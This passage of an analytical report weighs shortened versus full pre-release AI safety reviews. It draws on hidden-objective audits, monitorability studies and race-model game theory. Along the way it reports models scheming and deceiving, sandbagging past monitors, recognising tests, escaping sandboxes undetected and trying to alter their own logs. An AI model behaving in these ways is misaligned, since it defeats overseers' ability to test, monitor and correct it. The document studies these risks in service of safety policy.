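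Early testing is useful when the developer still has time to act on it. Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing that version even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. The schedule for Claude Opus 4.6 was tighter. According to Anthropic's system card (the report that a developer publishes with a model), Apollo received a first version on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

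The twelve-day review of Opus 4.6 was largely inconclusive rather than wrong, and a hurried project could easily mistake an inconclusive result for a pass.

The embedded assessments at OpenAI last longer, but they cover specific questions about the company's models and tests and do not determine whether a given model is fit for release.

### Searching for a hidden aim

The best evidence for a quick review comes from an exercise at Anthropic, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) by exploiting their flaws. The researchers invented 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents about them. They also trained it not to admit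 what it was doing.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong. They knew there was something to find but not what it was, which is close to the reviewers' position in the imaginary case. The three teams that could study the model's weights and search its training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it.

Three days is far less than ten weeks, which gives supporters of a shortened review some encouragement. But the answer was in the training data because the researchers had put it there. No document would describe a hidden aim that a model had acquired by accident in ordinary training. The result is better evidence about access than about speed. A short review by people who can examine the model's internals and read its training data is probably more useful than a long one by people who can only talk to it.

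Later work suggests that AI agents can take over some of the searching. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers had an AI agent play the same game. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13 per cent of the time, and pooling findings from many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. A project short of time could run thousands of these agents at once, although the human teams with full access still did better.

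*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, varied the task across 56 models, each hiding one of fourteen kinds of bad behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. An investigating agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents, as in the original exercise, were easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples, and extra training not to confess made detection harder still. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help the agent using them. Three successes out of four in 2025 therefore probably overstate how well a hurried team would do on a model whose training history it did not know.

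### Monitors that miss more

A project that deploys a partly reviewed model would have to make up for the missing tests with monitors. These are usually other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning, and raise an alarm or block an action. They suit a hurried project well because they operate from the day of release.

They are also becoming less reliable. In *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider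 audience, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures.

One of those properties is that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem, so a monitor can read it. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about forty. Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

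AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, which that figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

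Even the tests of monitors can mislead. Before a release there are no real attacks to learn from, so developers make up examples of an agent doing harm and count how many the monitor catches. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A reviewer with time for only one method might therefore greatly underestimate how many attacks the monitor misses.

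The automated tests that are easiest to speed up have a similar weakness, because a dangerous model could look harmless by deliberately doing badly, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test. For this reason, AISI cautions that good results on earlier Claude models do not show that those models would never undermine safety work in real use. It adds that it tests only a limited number of scenarios.

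Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. He warns that this helps only if the agents cannot tamper with the records. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents have already tried to alter their own logs, although they were open about it in their reasoning. A hurried review would therefore benefit from funding people to read the logs and storing those logs where the model cannot reach them.

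### What passing a test proves

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a few tests can achieve. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has hidden aims. Each test catches 70 per cent of such models and never fails a sound one, except that a tenth of the models with hidden aims recognise every test and always pass. After a model has passed *n* tests, the chance that it has hidden aims is:

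*P* = 0.2(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ) / [0.2(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ) + 0.8]

| Tests passed | Chance of hidden aims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| Any number | at least 2.4% |

The first two tests account for most of the reduction, and all the later ones together remove less than two percentage points. If a real review is anything like this, ten weeks could deliver most of the benefit of four months. More tests of the same sort cannot bring the figure below 2.4 per cent, because the remaining models pass all of them. Lowering it further would take a different kind of evidence, such as findings from a reliable method of looking inside the model.

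The earlier calculation suggests how good a ten-week review would need to be. In its middle case, the full review cuts the project's risk from 30 to 5 per cent and raises the chance that the rival goes first from 20 to 50 per cent. Suppose a ten-week review raises that chance to 38 per cent, roughly in proportion to its length. If finishing first is certain to stop the rival, the ten-week review is the best of the three choices as long as it brings the project's risk below about 17 per cent, a little over half of the full review's reduction. If finishing first has an even chance of stopping the rival, the ten-week review has to bring the risk below about 13 per cent, or two thirds of the full reduction.

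That is a respectable argument for a shortened review of an ordinary model. It is weaker in the imaginary case because the table describes models that pass, and the model under review has already shown deception that nobody can explain. After two more clean tests, the reviewers still could not tell whether the deception was a quirk of training or the model was now behaving more carefully.

### Can a full review give high assurance?

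Four months may not be enough either. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, criticises a rule much like the exemption. The rule requires a company to argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns.

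Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval. He expects the companies to carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. The judgements could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

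He would object even if auditors could identify every dangerous deployment, because a thief could steal a model that the company had rightly decided not to release, or the recipe for making it. Waiting until a model fails also leaves little room for error, and the company may be less able to stop than it thinks. Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now makes a sacrifice they can see.

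Amodei puts much more trust in assessment. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, that government agencies or licensed testers also examine the models, and that governments have the power to block training, internal use or release. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If the risk depends instead on developers' choices, somebody has to check those choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with hardly any argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

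The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Westover and Lifland mainly object to letting safety cases alone set the pace. Westover supports risk assessment as one input to decisions about pace, and Lifland supports all three of Amodei's proposals, including the power to block. Lifland expects contested judgement calls whatever the rules are, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

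The effect of the exemption depends largely on whether reviewers must show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. If they must show that it is safe, and Westover is right that nobody can, then no dangerously capable model should ever pass, and an exempt review amounts to a ban on such models. If they must show that it is dangerous, many flawed models will get through. But a review that cannot prove safety can still find danger, as Apollo did with the early version of Opus 4. Reviews are therefore worth continuing, though a pass should not be treated as a guarantee of safety after either ten weeks or four months.

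Westover would add limits that do not depend on anyone's judgement, such as a rule that developers may not use a model for AI research until it is six months old. He admits that pacing by safety case might also pause for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. He is less worried about this than the partners would be, since he thinks the United States leads China by several months.

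### The vaccines of 2020

Governments faced a similar choice between speed and testing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after its developers had tested it on 76 people but before the large trial began. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) waited for large trials. In October it asked manufacturers for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, and on 11 December it authorised its first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, after a trial with about 44,000 participants.

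The Americans saved time elsewhere. Companies ran stages of testing at the same time that they would normally have run in sequence. The government paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and FDA staff reviewed an application in three weeks that would normally have taken months. Russia gained little from its early approval. Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December, only nine days before the United States, partly because Russia had been slow to produce doses. Sputnik V turned out to work, with an efficacy of 91.6 per cent in interim results published in The Lancet in February 2021, but the officials who approved it in August 2020 could not have known that.

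A joint project could copy some of this. While the reviewers work, other staff could set up the monitors, prepare the data centres and agree with network operators on how to distribute repairs. If deploying an approved model would otherwise take three weeks, doing that work in advance would save three weeks without changing any of the tests.

The comparison with vaccines breaks down because a clean test result may prove less about an AI model. If none of about 22,000 vaccinated people in a trial suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 7,000, assuming the vaccine acts the same way outside the trial. A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case 30,000 clean runs may be no more reassuring than 300.

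Mistakes with vaccines are also easier to correct. In April 2021, American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. No trial of ordinary size would have found a harm that rare, but doctors noticed it. Because it did not spread from one patient to the next, stopping the injections could limit it. A project that lost control of an AI system could not count on stopping it in the same way, which is a reason to test AI systems more before release than vaccines.

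However, the harm from waiting for the vaccine trials was known, because thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day. The harm from waiting for an AI review depends on a guess about the rival. Waiting could do far more harm than the pandemic did if that guess is right, but it may do none if the guess is wrong.

### Between full review and release

While the review continues, the partners could let a small staff use the model on an isolated network, for example to look for weaknesses in their own countries' software. This would give the project some of the defensive value of its lead without exposing the public to the model. It would also let the reviewers observe the model doing real work, which additional computing power cannot replace.

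Internal use has its own dangers, however. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Anthropic responded in 2026 by giving an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before its staff could use it widely. That is a start, but the review was very short. In an incident that Rein cites, an OpenAI agent used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A project that wanted the benefit of restricted use would need people with the authority to stop a run at once. It would also have to keep the model from working on its successor.

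Staged release goes further by admitting a few outside users first and more later. The developer learns from each stage only if it lasts long enough for problems to appear. The Stack reported that OpenAI would roll out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers and all paying subscribers within the "next few days", which leaves hardly any time to learn from the first group. OpenAI did add monitoring for misalignment wherever outside users let the model operate tools, which took significant computing power. In the imaginary case, a first release limited to the operators of power grids and telephone networks would spread more slowly and be easier to reverse, and those are the users who would most need help against a hostile rival.

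The partners could also agree in advance on a minimum set of tests that must be run even in an emergency, and let whoever has the authority to shorten the review decide on the rest. A sensible minimum would include tests for dangerous capabilities, with a check for sandbagging, and an audit by people who can study the weights and the training data. It would also include a trial of the monitors against several kinds of attack and a security inspection. With enough staff and computing power, all of this might fit into ten weeks.

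The hardest item to include is an explanation of any serious warning sign found during the review, since nobody can promise how long that will take. Without it, the minimum would be much easier to meet but nearly worthless for a model like the one in the imaginary case. A rule that only set a number of weeks would have the same fault, because a team could spend all ten weeks on the easy tests. If the rule instead listed the questions reviewers must answer, the partners could release the model after ten weeks if the reviewers had traced the deception to a harmless quirk by then, but not if they were still guessing.

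## How rivals respond to a known rule: race models and an experiment

The calculations so far mostly assume that the rival's plans are fixed. But a project run by several governments could hardly keep its emergency rules secret, and a rival that knew them would plan around them.

Suppose the rival in the imaginary case learns that the project will suspend its review as soon as anyone else comes within three months of deployment. The rival then has two new reasons to hurry. It can no longer count on the project testing for four months, so each month of its own testing is more likely to make it lose the race. Its caution also achieves less, because if it loses, the world gets an unreviewed model from the project, which could harm the rival's own people.

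An exemption removes both reasons, but it also tempts the rival to skip just enough of its own tests to finish first, since it would know roughly how long the project needed. Economists and game theorists have built several models of such races, which help to work out when a rival would relax and when it would take advantage of the exemption.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues built one of the simplest race models. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the earlier calculation, which borrowed this model's measure of enmity, *e*, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another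 team's does and 0 in a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing a safety just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore stays in front as long as:

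*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower could win with a safety of 0.2, but it gets the same payoff by losing, which is worth half of the leader's 0.4.

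In this example, the leader runs a 60 per cent risk only because the follower could cut its own safety and overtake, even though the follower never builds anything. A project that suspends its review when a rival comes close behaves like this leader.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With *n* teams and capabilities between 0 and *µ*, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The cut also adds *ε* of risk in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when:

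*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If each team knows the other's capability, safety depends on the gap between their capabilities. That gap averages one third when capabilities are drawn at random from 0 to 1, so average safety falls to one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

The table applies their formulas to a few other cases, all with a capability range of 1.

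| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know how close it is, because each has to choose its level of safety for an average race. Fewer teams and less enmity between them also make it safer, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects.

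The model simplifies a great deal. It assumes that each team chooses once and cannot react later, that all teams feel the same enmity, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that only the winner's safety matters. It also assumes that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, which matters a lot for a safety review. If the capability range were three times as wide, so that full safety slowed a team relatively little, the 67 per cent in the first row would fall to 30 per cent.

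### If one team cannot cut its safety

An exemption would stop the project from cutting its safety, and the same set-up shows the rival's best reply. Assume, generously, that a model that passes the full review is perfectly safe, so the project's safety is always 1. If capabilities are public, the rival can win by choosing a safety level just under 1 − Δ, and it prefers this to losing whenever Δ is less than *e*.

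With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the rival wins with a safety of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent instead of 60 per cent. But the project loses the race. On the scale used earlier, where a catastrophe counts as 1, its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, the same as if it had cut its safety and won. The next table varies the lead and keeps the enmity at 0.5.

| Project's lead | Chance of disaster if it can cut safety | Chance of disaster if it cannot | Expected loss if it can | Expected loss if it cannot |
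|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 10% | 0.80 | **0.55** |
| 0.2 | 60% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 30% | **0.40** | 0.65 |

The exemption works better when the lead is short, though partners in an emergency are likely to feel the opposite. A project with a tiny lead must give up nearly all its safety to stay in front, so it is better off letting the rival win with a fairly safe system. A project with a longer lead can win while keeping more of its safety, but the exemption would prevent this. The exemption also fails if enmity is 1, because the rival then wins every close race and the project regards a rival's win as no better than a disaster.

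The result changes when nobody knows the capabilities, because the rival can no longer work out how much safety it has to give up. Consider an example with two teams, a capability range of 1 and an enmity of 1, which is a high value chosen to test the exemption under unfavourable conditions. If the rival expects the project to choose a safety of 0.2, its own best choice is 0.4. If it expects 0.5, it chooses 0.5, and if it knows the project will choose 1, it chooses about 0.82. The rival therefore takes more care when it expects the project to do so.

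With the exemption, the rival wins two races in three, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent. The project wins less often, but its model is always safe when it wins, so it gets a safe victory in 33 of 100 races instead of 25. The exemption therefore benefits even a project that considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

So a public rule about safety could work well alongside secrecy about capabilities. The partners might announce that every model must pass review without revealing how far along each model is. Armstrong and colleagues warn that such secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which is a serious drawback if the partners also hope for an agreement.

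Reducing enmity would help whether or not capabilities are public. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every team to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less. Suppose the teams pledge half the prize, and regard the donated half as 20 per cent as bad as a disaster when it goes to causes they would not have chosen. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster drops from 60 to 28 per cent, even without a safety rule. Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. The project could make its rival a similar offer, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits if the rival waits.

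Other models give more qualified support to binding promises. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments, and also that firms in a large enough market will race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

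### When rivals slow down together

In January 2026, someone at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh begin one of their two 2026 papers on AI races with this exchange. The firms they model can watch each other and react, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model.

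Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, as alignment research and institutions improve. There is no risk of disaster until the more advanced firm passes the threshold. Beyond it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as that firm moves further past the threshold. Each firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate *β* with its rival's.

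The danger depends only on the more advanced system, whereas in the earlier sum each deployed model added its own risk. So if the project and its rival are level and the rival races regardless, the project doesn't slow the growth of the danger by holding back. A project that is ahead can delay the danger by slowing down, but only until the rival catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare the danger of racing, which they summarise in one figure called the effective hazard, with two cut-offs:

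- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps two level firms at the safety threshold for good.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing here means that level firms advance no faster than the threshold.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cut-off is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, neither wants to pace. The upper cut-off is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is more because its own profits grow more slowly while its rival's progress keeps reducing them. If the danger exceeds the upper cut-off, a leader at the safety threshold gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

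So greater danger can make restraint easier, and so can patience. Faster safety research also helps, because it reduces what a firm can gain by racing ahead of the threshold.

Between the cut-offs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, two evenly matched firms would each be 16 per cent better off if both paced for good than if both raced for good. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then resumes racing itself, it ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed. The same slowdown would leave the firm better off if the rival were going to catch up and then pace. A public exemption matters most in this middle range, where a rival might be willing to hold back but needs reason to believe that the project will too.

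### Hidden progress and mistrust

Companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by hiding a firm's progress from its rival for a fixed time. A firm that breaks its word can race unseen, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead that the rival cannot close. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, but above the upper cut-off it can last however long the delay is.

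The danger also affects how long a delay the firms can tolerate. With the growth rates from the example above and a constant hazard whenever the leader is above the threshold, raising that hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest workable delay about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators such as METR to shorten the delay. In a joint project, outsiders whom the rival trusts would therefore have to confirm that the review is happening. A written exemption alone would do little to reassure a rival that suspects a secret programme.

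This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which more information increases the danger. The results differ because the teams in that model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they have to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so they can also use it to reward restraint. The partners in the imaginary case have three months, which leaves little time for anyone to respond. A rule that both sides had known and watched for years would be much more likely to change the rival's behaviour.

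Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, look more closely at trust. In their model, a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced system further, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, however competitive the market is. At that point, each knows that if it stops, the other will notice and prefer to stop too.

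If the news arrives slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. It becomes harder still if each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With their illustrative numbers and an average delay of two time units, three things can happen:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is reasonable, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
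- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, they may both stop at once or both race for ever.
- Above about 17 per cent, the chance that two reasonable firms race for ever has an upper limit, which shrinks as trust grows.

Those thresholds are low because disaster in the example is very likely and very harmful. They are not estimates of how much trust real governments need.

Faster news can also discourage a firm from stopping first, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and check. At one intermediate level of trust in the example, speeding up the news first removes the equilibrium in which both firms stop, and restores it only once news travels about four times as fast. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than either very little or a lot.

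An exemption could raise the rival's trust, since a project that never stops would be unlikely to adopt one and let outsiders check it. The project would learn nothing about the rival from its own exemption, so the partners would still have to find out whether the rival is the kind that stops.

Fudenberg and Koh note an exception to the rule that danger encourages restraint. If powerful systems remain dangerous after development stops, stopping no longer removes the risk. Restraint then depends on how fast the danger is growing, and a uniformly higher level of danger makes the race last longer because firms that already expect disaster have little left to protect. For the same reason, a rival that regarded catastrophe as almost certain might ignore the project's example.

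### A calibrated race between three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies how much competition speeds up AI development. It models three AI companies during the takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. The first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

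Racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, complete the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the best share for the industry would cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 6 per cent. That chance would be 4.1 per cent if every company also spent a quarter of its computing on safety research, instead of a twentieth.

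The gap comes from what each company counts when it considers a month's delay. With *N* companies, a company accepts the delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the chance of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what is at stake. The first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so the total is about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, the month has to lower the hazard by only 0.25 per cent, mainly because everyone slows together and nobody's chance of winning the prize falls.

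If one company alone cuts its research to the ideal share, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Gan emphasises that this is only 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Even so, 18 percentage points is a large reduction for one company to achieve, and its rivals slow down instead of speeding up to take advantage.

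They do not have to react that way. Near a level race, rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is large enough relative to their other stakes. With three companies, the prize has to be worth more than three times each company's other stake, while with two, any prize is large enough. Restraint should therefore work better in a race between one joint project and one rival than in a race between three companies. The two-way race would also be safer to begin with, since two racing companies run a 53 per cent risk.

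Gan also finds that safety work can encourage racing. If every company has to spend a quarter of its computing on safety but can choose its own speed, each raises research from 50 to 75 per cent of its computing, the most it can. Risk still falls, to about 54 per cent, but by less than if the companies had kept to their old speed. The White House Accord does not slow the race in this model, because it audits safety but does not limit speed. A review that can hold up a release affects both safety and speed, but only for the project that has to pass it.

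All these figures rest on judgements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and a figure of 40 per cent for development under safety cases from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 50 per cent research share is an assumption, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose that share. The model therefore cannot show that real companies race this hard. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, and that each company's research share stays constant.

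The gap is smaller if racing is assumed to be less risky. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. If the risk from racing is below about 12 per cent, no level of competition would lead companies to devote half their computing to research, so the calibration fails.

### People playing the race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* how people behave in a game of this kind. They recruited 471 participants online, paired them as competing companies, and could use data from 338 of them in their main analysis.

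In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, or the players split it if they were level. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

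The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results.

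In exploratory analyses, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had chosen unsafe in the previous round. Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this result is fragile. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant if the analysis left out how the player had begun. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, even the effect of the opponent's last move narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

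If the pattern is real, it supports the worry about suspension. Suspending the review would be an unsafe move that the rival could see, and many people respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should try to break this cycle, for example through monitoring and credible commitments to safe development.

However, the experiment did not test how people would treat an opponent who had committed in advance to play safe in every round, because players could not make such a commitment. The setbacks also hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas a loss of control would hurt everyone, and that might make people more careful. The participants were members of the public playing for about nine rounds, not governments with intelligence agencies. Since each choice depends on everything that came before, the link between one player's move and the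 next may not be causal. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had AI language models play the same game and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people.

### If the rival exploits the exemption

Under the experiment's rules, a calculating player could exploit an opponent who always plays safe. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. If both players always choose safe, each ends up with 59 points. A player who chooses unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. This strategy earns about 99 points on average and leaves the safe player with fewer than 9. Choosing unsafe in every round would earn only about 12.

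A clever rival would therefore exploit an exemption by taking just enough extra risk to finish first, like the rival in Armstrong's race. That is bad for the project that keeps its safety review, but it is less dangerous for the world than both developers abandoning their tests.

The benefit to the rival depends on how far extra speed improves its chances, which in the model of Roussel and colleagues depends on how unpredictable the technology is. If two states are level and one pauses while the other races, the one that pauses still has a 43 per cent chance of winning when uncertainty is high (0.5 on their scale), but only 18 per cent when it is low (0.1). The rival therefore has less reason to exploit the project's rule when it is hard to predict which developer will make the next breakthrough.

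Small reactions by the rival could still reverse the result of the earlier calculation. In its middling case, completing the review had an expected loss only 0.020 lower than suspending it. That advantage disappears if knowing the rule raises the rival's chance of going first from 50 to a little over 53 per cent. A very small advantage remains if the rival's chance rises to 60 per cent but the rival also uses the time to cut its own risk of catastrophe from 50 to 40 per cent. Suspension could also do worse than calculated. If the rival hurried in response and went first 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, the expected loss from suspending the review would rise from 0.370 to 0.405.

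A more basic objection is that an unconditional promise removes a threat that deters cheating. In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is in the middle range, two firms can keep pacing, even if each sees the other's progress late, because each will race if it discovers that the other has cheated. A project that could never respond to cheating would give its rival less reason to keep pacing. Above the upper cut-off, the danger is enough to restrain both firms, and each can keep to the safe pace whatever the other has done. An exemption with no exceptions therefore suits a race that both sides believe is extremely dangerous, but is riskier when the rival thinks the danger is moderate.

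But the exemption covers only the safety review. If a rival cheats, the partners could still respond by suspending their political vetoes, spending more on computing or restricting the rival's supply of chips. Those responses would punish the rival without exposing everyone to an unreviewed model. The partners could also make the rule harder to exploit by listing the questions the review must answer instead of setting its length in months. The rival would then know that the project will finish its review, but not the date it has to beat.

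## Absolute and marginal risk: what AI companies' policies say about rivals

AI companies have faced a smaller version of the partners' problem, and several have written into their safety policies what happens to their own safeguards when a competitor is less careful. What they wrote depends on whether they measure absolute or marginal risk. A model's absolute risk is the total chance that it causes harm, while its marginal risk is the harm it adds to what would happen anyway.

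Much of the dispute over the exemption is a dispute between these two standards. Partners who say that a rival's progress does not make the project's model safer want the reviewers to look at absolute risk, while those who reply that the rival's success could be worse want them to look at marginal risk. But someone could accept the marginal standard and still want the exemption, for instance because nobody can estimate marginal risk reliably during an emergency.

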